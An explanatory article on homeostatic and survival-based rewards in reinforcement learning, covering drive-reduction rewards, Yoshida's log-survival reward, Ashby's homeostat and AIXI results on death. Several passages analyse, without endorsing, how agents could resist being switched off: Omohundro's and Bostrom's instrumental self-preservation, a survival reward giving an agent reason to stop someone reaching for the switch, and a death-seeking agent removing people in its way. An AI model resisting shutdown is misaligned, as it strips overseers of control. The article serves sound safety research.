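# Homeostatic and survival-based rewards: when artificial agents are built to preserve themselves

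## Reward, homeostasis and the two ways of valuing survival

Homeostatic rewards are training signals that depend on an artificial agent's internal condition, such as the charge in its battery, the temperature of its motors, or the food in a simulated stomach. Survival-based rewards depend on whether the agent is still running or how long it lasts. Neuroscientists use such rewards to model hunger and thirst, roboticists use them to keep machines running without a human attendant, and a few AI researchers have proposed them as a way to make AI systems safer.

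All these kinds of agents tend to stay in working order, but for different reasons. The reasons matter when somebody wants to turn the agent off, or when the easiest way to earn reward no longer involves staying in working order. Telling these reasons apart requires some theory from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

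### Rewards, and what comes after the last one

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step the agent receives information about the current *state*, picks an *action*, and gets back a new state and a single number, the *reward*. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*, which may be a small lookup table or a large neural network. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over the long run. This can mean accepting less reward now to get more later. For example, a robot that stops work to recharge gets no reward on the way to the charger but makes up for it afterward.

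The designer chooses the reward, and reinforcement learning theory puts almost no limits on the choice. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. By convention, the reward counts as coming from outside the agent, even when a circuit in a robot's body computes it, because an agent that could set its own reward would have nothing to learn. The same convention puts the battery outside the agent, so the learning algorithm treats a falling charge as a change in the environment.

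Most designs also discount. The quantity that the agent learns to maximize is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an endless run of rewards of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. With γ at 0.99 it adds up to 100, so the agent gives the distant future far more weight.

Some tasks have no natural stopping point, while others come in *episodes*, such as a game, a trip through a maze, or a robot's run until its battery goes flat. Textbooks conventionally cover both with one formula by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and in which every reward is zero. When an episode ends with the agent's death, this convention gives death a value of zero. Whether that is good or bad depends on the rewards the agent would have collected by carrying on. Suppose the designer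 writes nothing about death into the reward, and γ is 0.9. If each further step brings a reward of 1, carrying on forever is worth 10, and dying forfeits all of it. If each step brings −1, a common way of making a robot hurry out of a maze, carrying on forever is worth −10, so death, at 0, is better.

Adding 2 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every state by 2/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ = 0.9, and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the maze, the same shift turns the reward per step from −1 into +1, while the value after the exit stays at zero. The robot now earns more by avoiding the exit than by finding it.

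### Charging in order to deliver

Something has *terminal value* for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent values it only as a means to something else. For example, one delivery robot might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, while another earns, at every step, a reward equal to the fraction of charge left in its battery. Both will learn the way to the charger, and someone who saw them only there could not tell which one values charge for its own sake.

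The two robots would respond differently to an urgent parcel. Suppose delivering it is worth 20 to the first robot but would drain its battery for good, and the ordinary deliveries it would otherwise make are worth 10 after discounting. The first robot gets more total reward by delivering the parcel, because charge is valuable to it only as a means of making deliveries. The second robot is rewarded for charge itself, so it would not make the trip for any parcel, and once docked it has little reason to move at all.

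Even the second robot is rewarded for battery charge, which usually accompanies survival, rather than for survival itself. A robot with a full battery and a burning motor would keep earning the maximum reward until it stopped. A trained policy can also pick up habits that the reward as written does not specify, so designers have to test behavior as well as read the reward.

Switching off either robot would end its rewards, and a well-known argument in AI safety starts from that observation. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that a chess-playing robot plays no more chess once it has been destroyed or turned off. Actions that lead there therefore score very low by the robot's own measure, and a sufficiently capable robot will act to prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the point in *The Superintelligent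 Will*. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these aims. An agent may place no terminal value on its own survival and still, under fairly broad conditions, have a reason to survive.

The thesis applies only when an agent's goal concerns the future and the agent's presence would help achieve it. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself might have little reason to preserve any one copy. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since tested the thesis with decision theory, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow finds that rationality makes such an agent more likely to favor certain choices, including those that leave less to chance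 and those that preserve its present desires.

An instrumental reason to survive lasts only as long as the goal it serves. When there are no parcels left, the first delivery robot loses nothing by stopping, but a robot rewarded for survival itself would still have a reason to keep running. Because either kind of reason can lead an agent to resist being switched off, an observer can't tell from resistance alone whether anyone rewarded the agent for staying on.

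### Homeostasis and the limits of the body

The idea of building survival into agents comes from physiology. In 1865 the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote of a *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word *homeostasis* in 1926 while clarifying Bernard's idea, according to the medical reference StatPearls. Cannon's concept was fairly loose, and his 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body* describes a condition "which may vary, but which is relatively constant" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Homeostasis Quotes*). *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) recounts how the cyberneticists, who studied control in animals and machines, later narrowed the concept to negative feedback, in which a deviation sets off a response that opposes it.

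Blood sugar was a stock example of homeostasis. In *Design for a Brain*, the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1952) explains that the concentration of glucose in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. If it drops below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite rises. If it climbs too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and eventually the kidneys excrete the excess in the urine.

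Appetite stands out in that list because it works only if the animal goes and eats. Ashby counted both reflexes inside the body and behavior outside it as homeostasis. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope must search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. He also included learning. A kitten meeting its first fire may paw at it or walk into it, but an experienced cat sits where its skin stays neither too hot nor too cold.

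Ashby also wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply without referring to minds. On his account, an animal survives as long as its behavior takes none of its *essential variables* outside given limits. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man will soon die if it falls from 120 millimeters of mercury to 30, whereas hair length is not, because cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect.

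That definition includes limits but no ideal value. StatPearls credits the separate idea of an ideal value, or *set point*, to James Hardy. A diagram in roboticist Naoto Yoshida's *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows both, with energy on one axis and water on the other. A shaded region, the *viability zone*, contains every combination at which the agent is alive, and a star inside it marks the optimal state.

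It matters which of the two a designer uses, because a reward that tracks distance from the set point usually favors survival but can rank two states in the wrong order. In a made-up example, energy and water each range from 0 to 100, the agent dies if either falls below 10, and the set point is 60 for both. An agent with energy at 60 and water at 15 is 45 units from the set point, while an agent with both at 25 is about 50 units away in a straight line. The first is 5 units from death and the second is 15. If both levels drain at the same speed, the first agent will die sooner even though it is closer to the set point.

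### A machine that searched at random

Ashby built the homeostat to show that keeping variables within limits could produce adaptive behavior without any plan. The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top whose tilt from its central position represented an essential variable. Each unit sent out an electric current proportional to its magnet's tilt, which pushed on the other units' magnets and so changed their currents. Depending on the wiring, the four magnets either settled in the center and resisted being moved, or swung away from it after the slightest push.

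The machine's novel feature was its stepping switches. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from center, a relay closed and moved a switch to a new setting, which changed the direction and strength of the incoming current. Ashby had taken the values for these settings from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back within bounds, so the machine kept the first setting that worked.

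In one trial Ashby ran a single unit feeding back into itself and reversed its wiring by hand. The magnet's movement became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the wiring again, the switch went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable one. Ashby pointed out that an ordinary autopilot connected backward to an airplane's ailerons would keep making a roll worse, whereas a homeostat in its place would switch away from the wrong response once the roll grew large enough.

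The homeostat had no reward and did not sum outcomes over the future. It also had no foresight and reacted only after a variable had crossed its limit, so for anything mortal that limit would have to be set well inside the viability zone. When a setting failed, the homeostat learned only that it had failed. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, argues that the design could not scale because it searched at random, and proposes replacing the random search with reinforcement learning.

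### Hull's drives

One candidate for the reward in reinforcement learning comes from Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, who held that animals learn whatever relieves a need. Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949* proposes that a response becomes more likely when it occurs together with a drop in the nerve signals characteristic of a need. When a hungry animal eats, for example, its hunger signals weaken, and it becomes more likely to repeat what it was doing. The effect is weaker the longer relief takes to arrive, roughly as discounting in reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards.

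Hull called the motivating force behind such behavior *drive*. Omohundro later used "drives" for the instrumental tendencies of his chess robot, which involve nothing like hunger. In reinforcement learning, the term now means a measure of how far the internal state is from its set point, and it grows with that distance. Hull's curve for hunger, by contrast, rose to a peak at about 59 hours without food and then fell, reaching the threshold for any response at around 100 hours, because starvation weakens the animal.

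In the modern version, developed by the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, the agent's reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. A meal gives a hungry agent a positive reward and an overfed one a negative reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents this as an answer to where rewards come from, a question that standard reinforcement learning leaves to the designer.

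### Where survival enters a design

Rewarding a learning agent for the state of its internal variables, as the drive-reduction formula does, is the most literal way to give it homeostasis. The designer rewards the condition of the body and relies on survival to follow. Whether it does depends on how the rewards add up as well as on the physiology. If the reward is a penalty for every unit of distance from the set point, it can never rise above zero, and an agent in chronically poor condition would get a higher total reward by dying, because death ends the penalties.

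A designer can also reward an agent for staying alive, most simply with an *alive bonus*, a fixed positive reward for every step the agent keeps running. In a standard exercise, where a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step before the pole falls. A penalty of 1 when the pole falls, with no reward before then, favors the same behavior, provided that later rewards are discounted, because the penalty then counts for less the later it comes.

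The two approaches overlap. Yoshida set out to maximize the probability of staying alive over many steps and derived a reward equal to the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next step. In his test world, a grid of nine squares with food and a harmful object, the battery's part of that reward is −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the charge on a scale of 0 to 100. This term penalizes distance from a set point of 60 and is never positive. If rewards were added up only until death, an early death would therefore score higher than a long life at half charge. The derivation avoids this problem because it adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps.

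In other designs, the reward is unrelated to the agent's body or survival, and death only ends the episode. The parcel robot is an example if its battery can go flat for good. Survival then has only instrumental value, which depends on the rewards still to come. The robot should guard its battery if it can still make deliveries that earn high rewards, but let it run down if only penalties remain.

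Finally, survival can shape agents through selection. An evolutionary method runs many policies, keeps the ones that last longest, varies them slightly and runs them again. How long an agent lasts is its *fitness*, which determines whether it leaves descendants, so no individual needs to receive a reward during its life. Ashby compared the settling of his own machines to natural selection and explained both by the truism that what destroys itself does not persist. An agent bred this way may stay near a charger because ancestors that did so lasted longer, even if nothing in its program represents death.

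## Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward

Theories of homeostatic regulation explain why a cold animal needs warmth, but not how it learns which actions will warm it. Reinforcement learning explains the learning but does not specify what the reward is. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin combined the two by computing the reward from the state of the body. They then tested the idea in a set of small simulations in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Other researchers have since given nearly the same reward to simulated animals that must learn to walk in order to eat.

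### From internal state to reward

The theory describes the body by a list of numbers, H, such as its glucose level and its temperature. A matching list, H*, holds the set points. The drive D turns the gaps between the two lists into a single number:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m), with n > m > 1

A meal, or any other event, changes the internal state from Hₜ to Hₜ₊₁, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

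r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

With n = 4, m = 2 and energy as the only variable, the drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose a meal supplies 5 units. If the agent's deficit is 10, the meal lowers the drive from 100 to 25, so the reward is 75. At a deficit of 5, the reward is 25. At the set point, the reward is −25, because the meal leaves the agent 5 units above it.

The exponents matter. If n equaled m, the drive from a single need would just be the size of the deficit, and the meal would be worth 5 to any agent at least 5 units short. Making n larger than m makes food more rewarding to a hungrier agent. The root m makes needs compete: if the agent with an energy deficit of 10 also has a water deficit of 10, the meal is worth only about 38 instead of 75. With m at 1, thirst would have no effect on the value of food. (The 2011 paper has the exponents the wrong way round in its inequality, which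 would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal.)

Keramati and Gutkin chose this shape to match animal behavior. Rats that must press a lever more and more times for food keep working longer when they are hungrier or the portions are larger. Animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behavior. The formula also predicts that a meal larger than the deficit earns less reward than one that matches it. At a deficit of 10, a meal of 10 earns the maximum of 100, a meal of 15 earns 75, and a meal of 20 earns nothing. In older models, reward was the need multiplied by the size of the meal, so it kept rising with the portion.

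### Why maximizing reward keeps the body stable

The central result of the theory is that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can. The proof takes a few lines. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

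R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so any policy that maximizes R also minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. The same algebra works for an infinite life if the drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the final term to zero. If a life ends away from the set point, the final term remains, so the proof does not show how an agent that can die will behave.

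The equivalence disappears without discounting. When γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. An agent with a deficit of 10 that eats 10 units at once receives a reward of 100. A second agent starts with the same deficit but lets it grow to 20 before eating 20 units. It loses 300, then gains 400, and also ends with 100. When γ is 0.9, the second agent's gain shrinks to 360 and its total to 60, while the first agent still receives 100.

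Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future, because without discounting they would have no reason to avoid dangerous detours. A reviewer, whose comments appear alongside Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, called the argument bizarre. It assumes that a body can be heated from 37°C to 45°C and then cooled down again, but an animal that reaches 45°C never recovers. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. The objection is strong as a point about biology. It matters less for building artificial agents, since a designer can set γ below 1 for any reason, but it does show that the whole model assumes the agent can always recover.

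A designer could reach the same best policy by simply charging the agent for its drive at every step. The advantage of rewarding the fall in drive becomes clear when the formula is split in two:

r = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

Over an endless life, the first part adds up to D₀ whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best, but it gives immediate feedback on whether the last step helped. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an addition *reward shaping*, and Yoshida and colleagues note the connection in their 2025 review. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) presents a general theory of how to control the whole spread of an agent's possible total rewards, and arrives at Keramati and Gutkin's reward from a different starting point.

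### Caution and its limits

The curved drive makes an agent averse to risk. An agent with a deficit of 10 might have to choose between a certain meal of 5 and a coin toss between a meal of 10 and no meal. The certain meal gives a reward of 75, while the toss gives either 100 or 0, an average of 50. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that started at its set point could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied just enough energy on average to replace what it used, but one supplied it more erratically. The agent learned to prefer the steadier compartment.

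Keramati and Gutkin suggest that organisms avoid such gambles because a severe imbalance, however unlikely, could kill them. But the reward doesn't specify which imbalances are fatal, and avoiding a gamble can also be fatal. Suppose the agent with the deficit of 10 must get within 4 units of its set point to survive the night. The certain meal leaves it 5 units away from it, so it dies. The coin toss gives it an even chance of surviving, but the drive-reduction reward still favors the certain meal.

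### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry or warm themselves before they are cold, since doing so moves the body away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin used a 1980 rat experiment by J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham as their test case. The experimenters gave each rat a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and measured the rat's temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after the injection. On the first day the temperature fell sharply, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to heat up in advance.

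In the simulation, the agent sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. The ethanol arrives an hour later in both cases. The score for each choice is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Doing nothing leads to a larger deviation from the set point, and so a larger punishment. Across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became steadily more common. When the ethanol did not arrive, the agents overshot the set point, as the rats had done.

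Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper works out how much an animal should warm up before it gets cold. Suppose the animal knows that the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees, and the drive is the square of the deviation. If it waits, its deviation is 0 and then 2 degrees, and the drives add up to 4. If it shivers to warm up by 1 degree beforehand, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, and the drives add up to 2. When the discount factor γ is just below 1, the best response is to warm up by half the expected drop. At γ = 1, every amount of shivering gives a total reward of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

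Another reviewer of the 2014 paper saw little new in it, because under the *incentive salience* theory of motivation, animals already respond to cues whose value they have learned, whether or not they are in need. Keramati and Gutkin replied, in effect, that incentive salience multiplies a cue's learned value by the animal's present need. The rat's temperature is still normal when the cue sounds, so on their reading the theory gives the rat no reason to warm up. Both theories also differ from accounts of *allostasis*, or predictive regulation, that treat anticipation as a reflex. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue warns of cold.

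The same foresight lets an agent accept a worse state now for a better one later. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which a rise in temperature above normal helps the immune system recover from the disturbance caused by an infection. A policy that minimizes drive over the long run can allow the fever, whereas a simple thermostat would counteract it.

### Agents that wander toward the brink

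Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents rarely need to find out which internal states are lethal, which trial and error seems poorly suited to teach. They simulated an agent with one internal variable, which had a set point of 0 and started at 30. On each trial the agent moved the variable up or down by one unit. Its first moves were random because it had not yet learned anything.

A random walker seldom goes far in one direction, since the chance of moving outward five times in a row is 1 in 32, and ten times in a row about 1 in 1,000. Each outward step also brings a punishment, so when the agent returns to a state, it is less likely to go outward again. Over a million trials, one agent never got more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin also ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials each. On average the agents settled at the set point, and the largest deviation any of them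 reached was 61. Extreme deviations stayed rare when they changed the starting point, the exponents or the amount of exploration, and even when they removed discounting. The agents therefore seem to stay near the set point because each outward step is punished immediately, not because of the result in the equivalence proof.

The agents in this model cannot die, however. An agent at 61 walks back, as it would from 1. If the fatal limit were at 60, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have crossed it. If it were at 35, about 1 agent in 32 would have walked straight into it on its first five moves. The simulation shows that the agents turn around fairly soon, but whether they do so in time to survive depends on how far away the fatal limit is, and the drive formula doesn't include that distance. The agents also had an unusually easy task, since they could change their internal state at will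 and didn't have to look for food.

### Bodies that run down

In the original theory, the internal state doesn't change if the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point and rest there forever. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) instead modeled a body that keeps changing by itself, and replaced the separate time steps with continuous time. With integrals in place of sums, the total reward becomes D₀ + ln(γ)·J, where D₀ is the initial drive and J is the discounted drive over the agent's future. Because ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1, maximizing reward is still equivalent to minimizing discounted drive.

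Their simulated agent lives in a closed, flat world with unlimited food at fixed places. Too much muscle fatigue stops it from running and then from walking, and too little sleep eventually leaves it able only to sleep. The agent is given its drive from the start but has to learn how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how the body and the surroundings will change, while another estimates future drive. After training, this estimate was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked.

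*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on a version with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent started with little of either. By 6,000 iterations it was roughly holding the first resource at its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the set point for the second. In longer runs of up to 14,000 iterations, both levels stayed close to their set points.

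Early in these runs, while the agent was still exploring, both levels fell below zero. Laurencon and colleagues describe this as a state of shock, but the agent kept searching with a negative amount of food in its body. They contrast this with experiments that stop when the internal state goes out of range. Continuing the run gives the agent time to learn, but it also means that the agent reached its final, stable behavior only after passing through a state that would have killed an animal.

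### Learning to walk in order to eat

Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, described earlier homeostatic agents as limited to small-scale problems. They combined the reward with deep reinforcement learning, in which a multilayer neural network chooses the actions. Yoshida had already used this approach to control an agent's joints directly. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, tested several rewards from earlier studies on this kind of task and found that the difference in drive worked best. Its immediate feedback is a likely reason. According to Laurencon and colleagues, the same work found that a plain reward for catching food did not produce homeostasis. Such a reward is the same for every meal, however much the agent has already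 eaten.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints. It has two internal nutrients, red and blue, and lives in a walled arena with ten balls of food for each. Every twentieth of a second, a neural network receives 27 numbers about the animal's posture and movement, 40 about the distance to food in each direction, and its 2 nutrient levels, and sets the force on each joint. The reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The drive is the sum of the squared deviations of the two nutrient levels from their set points, so hunger for one nutrient doesn't reduce the value of the other.

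The animal dies, ending the run, if either nutrient level passes −1 or 1, so it can die from overeating as well as starvation. Both set points are 0. A ball of food adds 0.1 to one nutrient, and each step uses up 0.00015 of both. If the animal started at its set points and ate nothing, it would last about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time. Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps. The network learned to walk, steer and choose food, although the reward has no terms for these behaviors. Yoshida and colleagues have also used the approach on a physical robot.

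Yoshida and colleagues also tested how the trained agents ate when their diet had an unbalanced mix of two nutrients. Biologists have found that some real animals keep the combined error in both nutrients as small as possible, some balance a surplus of one against an equal shortage of the other, and some regulate one and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward by changing only the agents' metabolism. For example, when the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, the agents ate until the surplus and shortage were about equal.

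They could also change the behavior by changing the reward. As they raised the weight on blue from equal to 16 times the weight on red, the animals controlled blue more tightly and let red drift, even though too much red could still kill them. If every ball contained four parts red to one part blue, keeping blue at its set point for the 8,000-step test would take 60 balls, which would push red to 3.6, past the fatal limit of 1. On some diets, so few of the 20 animals in each condition survived the test that Yoshida and colleagues left the results out. The weights describe how much the designer cares about each deviation, and an agent that follows them can still die from overeating.

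### One learner for each need, and agents with memory

All of these agents use a single learner to handle every need. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), by Dulberg and colleagues, gives each need its own learner. As Yoshida and colleagues describe the design, each learner handles only its own variable and competes with the others to determine the agent's next action, so one might favor water while another favors food. The results suggest that the divided agent learns more efficiently in complex environments than one with a single learner. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines the needs in one reward, so thirst lowers the value of food, whereas the divided agent keeps a separate reward for each need and the needs conflict only when it chooses an action.

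Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, studied a different problem, in which food moves around. Agents chose among three options, only one of which had food. Choosing the right one brought a meal 90 percent of the time, but the food had a 1 percent chance of moving on each step. A meal added 0.12 to the agent's energy, and each step used 0.05. The agent died if its energy moved 1 unit from the set point in either direction. An agent that guesses at random gets a meal on 30 percent of steps but needs one on about 42 percent to break even, so guessing leads to starvation.

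Plain homeostatic agents, which sensed only their current energy, survived for long only when the food happened to stay in one place. Yoshida then gave agents a network with memory and added their last action as an input. These agents could tell from changes in their energy whether that action had helped, and they learned to search again when the food moved. They outlived the plain agents, and did better still when they received their last four energy readings rather than only the latest. Agents that received the reward as an input did best, and soon reached the limit of 2,000 steps.

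*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the reward beyond the agent's own body. The reward is still proportional to the fall in drive, but in one condition the agent can sense a partner's internal state as well as its own. The aim is to find out when agents that look after their own bodies will also look after someone else's.

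## Rewards for staying alive, and agents that prefer to die

Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula measures how far the body is from its ideal state, which is only a rough guide to how soon the agent will die. A designer can instead base the reward on the agent's chance of dying. Yoshida did this in 2016, objecting that earlier researchers had written their survival rewards by hand, with no guarantee that an agent maximizing them would learn to survive.

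### The logarithm of the chance of survival

In Yoshida's formulation, the agent's goal is to maximize the probability of being alive at every one of the next T steps. Each state has its own chance of surviving the next step, and the chance of surviving a whole run is the product of these. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up and does not multiply them, so Yoshida takes logarithms. A run with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has an overall survival probability of 0.405. The three logarithms are −0.105, −0.105 and −0.693, and their sum, about −0.904, is the logarithm of 0.405. The reward for each step is therefore

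r = log P(alive at the next step)

An agent that is certain to survive earns a reward of 0, and any risk of death lowers the reward. The penalty would be infinite if the chance of survival were zero, so Yoshida replaces the sharp edge of the viability zone with a chance of survival that falls smoothly and never reaches zero.

For a single run, these rewards add up to the log-probability of survival. But a policy produces many different runs, and the average of their log-probabilities is lower than the logarithm of their average probability. Yoshida proves that maximizing the reward raises a lower bound on the policy's log-probability of survival. (The negative of this bound is a *free energy*, a quantity that also appears in a theory of how organisms stay alive.) The bound and the probability can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives a 50 percent chance of survival in every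 run, and another gives 90 percent in half its runs and 20 percent in the rest. The second keeps the agent alive more often, 55 percent of the time, but its average logarithm is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first. An agent trained on this reward would choose the first policy and die slightly more often.

In Yoshida's test world, the battery loses 1 unit per step and gains 5 from food. The agent can move in four directions or eat, but it isn't told which of the two objects is food and which is poison. Eating poison halves its chance of surviving the step. The battery's contribution to that chance is 1 at the set point of 60, about 0.90 at 50 and 0.03 at 0. It falls to 0.20 at 100, so a full battery is as dangerous as one at 20. In this world, staying alive means staying near the set point because Yoshida defined the danger by the distance from it.

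The agent learned using a table of estimated values, one for each combination of situation and action. An agent acting at random had a median lifetime of at most 25 steps, and the trained agent's grew well beyond that. The trained agent kept its battery near 60, and the median amount of poison it ate was zero. In the 2018 follow-up, Yoshida reports that agents with the same kind of reward also learned to eat food and avoid poison when they had to rely on visual input.

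### What happens when the agent dies

Yoshida's derivation adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, but in the experiment the sum ends when the agent dies. After each step, the program randomly decides whether the agent survives. If it dies, the episode ends and a new one begins with the battery at 60. Yoshida doesn't specify a penalty for dying or a value for the state after death, which by the usual convention is zero.

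This means that, without discounting, a much longer life can earn almost the same total reward. An agent with a constant 1 percent risk of death per step lives for 100 steps on average and loses about 0.01 on each, so its expected total is about −1.005. An agent with a risk of 0.1 percent lives ten times as long and loses a tenth as much per step, for a total of about −1.0005. The longer life is better by less than 0.005. Discounting restores most of the difference. At Yoshida's γ of 0.95, the totals are −0.17 and −0.02.

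For an agent with poor prospects, the preference can reverse. If the battery were stuck at 20, the rest of the agent's life would be worth about −2. Suppose this agent must choose between a 1 percent and a 40 percent risk of dying before its next step. The riskier option is worth more, −1.65 compared with −1.89, because an early death cancels the penalties still to come. If those penalties counted in full whether or not the agent died, as they do in the derivation, the riskier option would be worth −2.41 and the safer one −1.91, so the agent would choose the safer one.

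Yoshida's trained agents had little to gain from dying. Within 5 units of the set point, the battery penalty is at most 0.025 per step, or 0.5 over an endless life at γ = 0.95, while a single bite of poison brings an immediate penalty of 0.69. The log-survival reward therefore deters any death that the designer's formula predicts, but no others. If the formula does not account for a person switching the agent off, being switched off ends the penalties without adding a new one. If the formula lowers the survival probability when somebody reaches for the switch, the reward gives the agent a strong reason to stop them.

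### The sign of the reward

The theory of AIXI offers a more general treatment. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to reason about very capable agents. Some of the environment programs it considers stop producing output, and no general method can exclude them in advance, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

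Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the agent gives 0.7 to one possible observation and 0.2 to the other, it expects to die with probability 0.1. They prove that such an agent acts exactly as it would under the textbook convention that gives death a value of zero. Its program never states that value, but expected reward is a sum over the futures in which the agent observes something, so the futures in which it dies add nothing.

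Two theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has positive value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, even though the gaps between the rewards stay the same. The designer can prevent this by modeling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

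The theorems cover only certain death, and an agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first is safe and gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The paper's discounting halves the weight of each successive reward, so always choosing the first action has a value of 1 and always choosing the second has a value of 2/3. If the second action gave a reward of more than 3, the agent would choose it and would probably be dead within a few steps.

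Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent built to prefer death would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, which rely on a condition that somebody has to specify and enforce and that a clever agent might get around, this one would depend only on the agent's own preferences. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. An agent that preferred death would also have a reason to remove anything in its way, including people who wanted it to keep working.

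### Survivors underestimate the danger

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses: the true, risky environment, and a version of it with the risk of death removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Each time the agent survives a real risk, it finds the safe version more credible relative to the true one. As its history grows, its estimate of the chance of dying on the next step falls toward zero, whatever the true risk.

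Suppose an agent initially assigns equal probability to being in a safe world and being in one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, and the two worlds otherwise look identical. If the agent is in the dangerous world and survives ten steps, it assigns that world a probability of 26 percent and estimates its risk of dying at the next step as 2.6 percent. If it survives fifty steps, its estimate falls to about 0.05 percent, although the true risk is still 10 percent.

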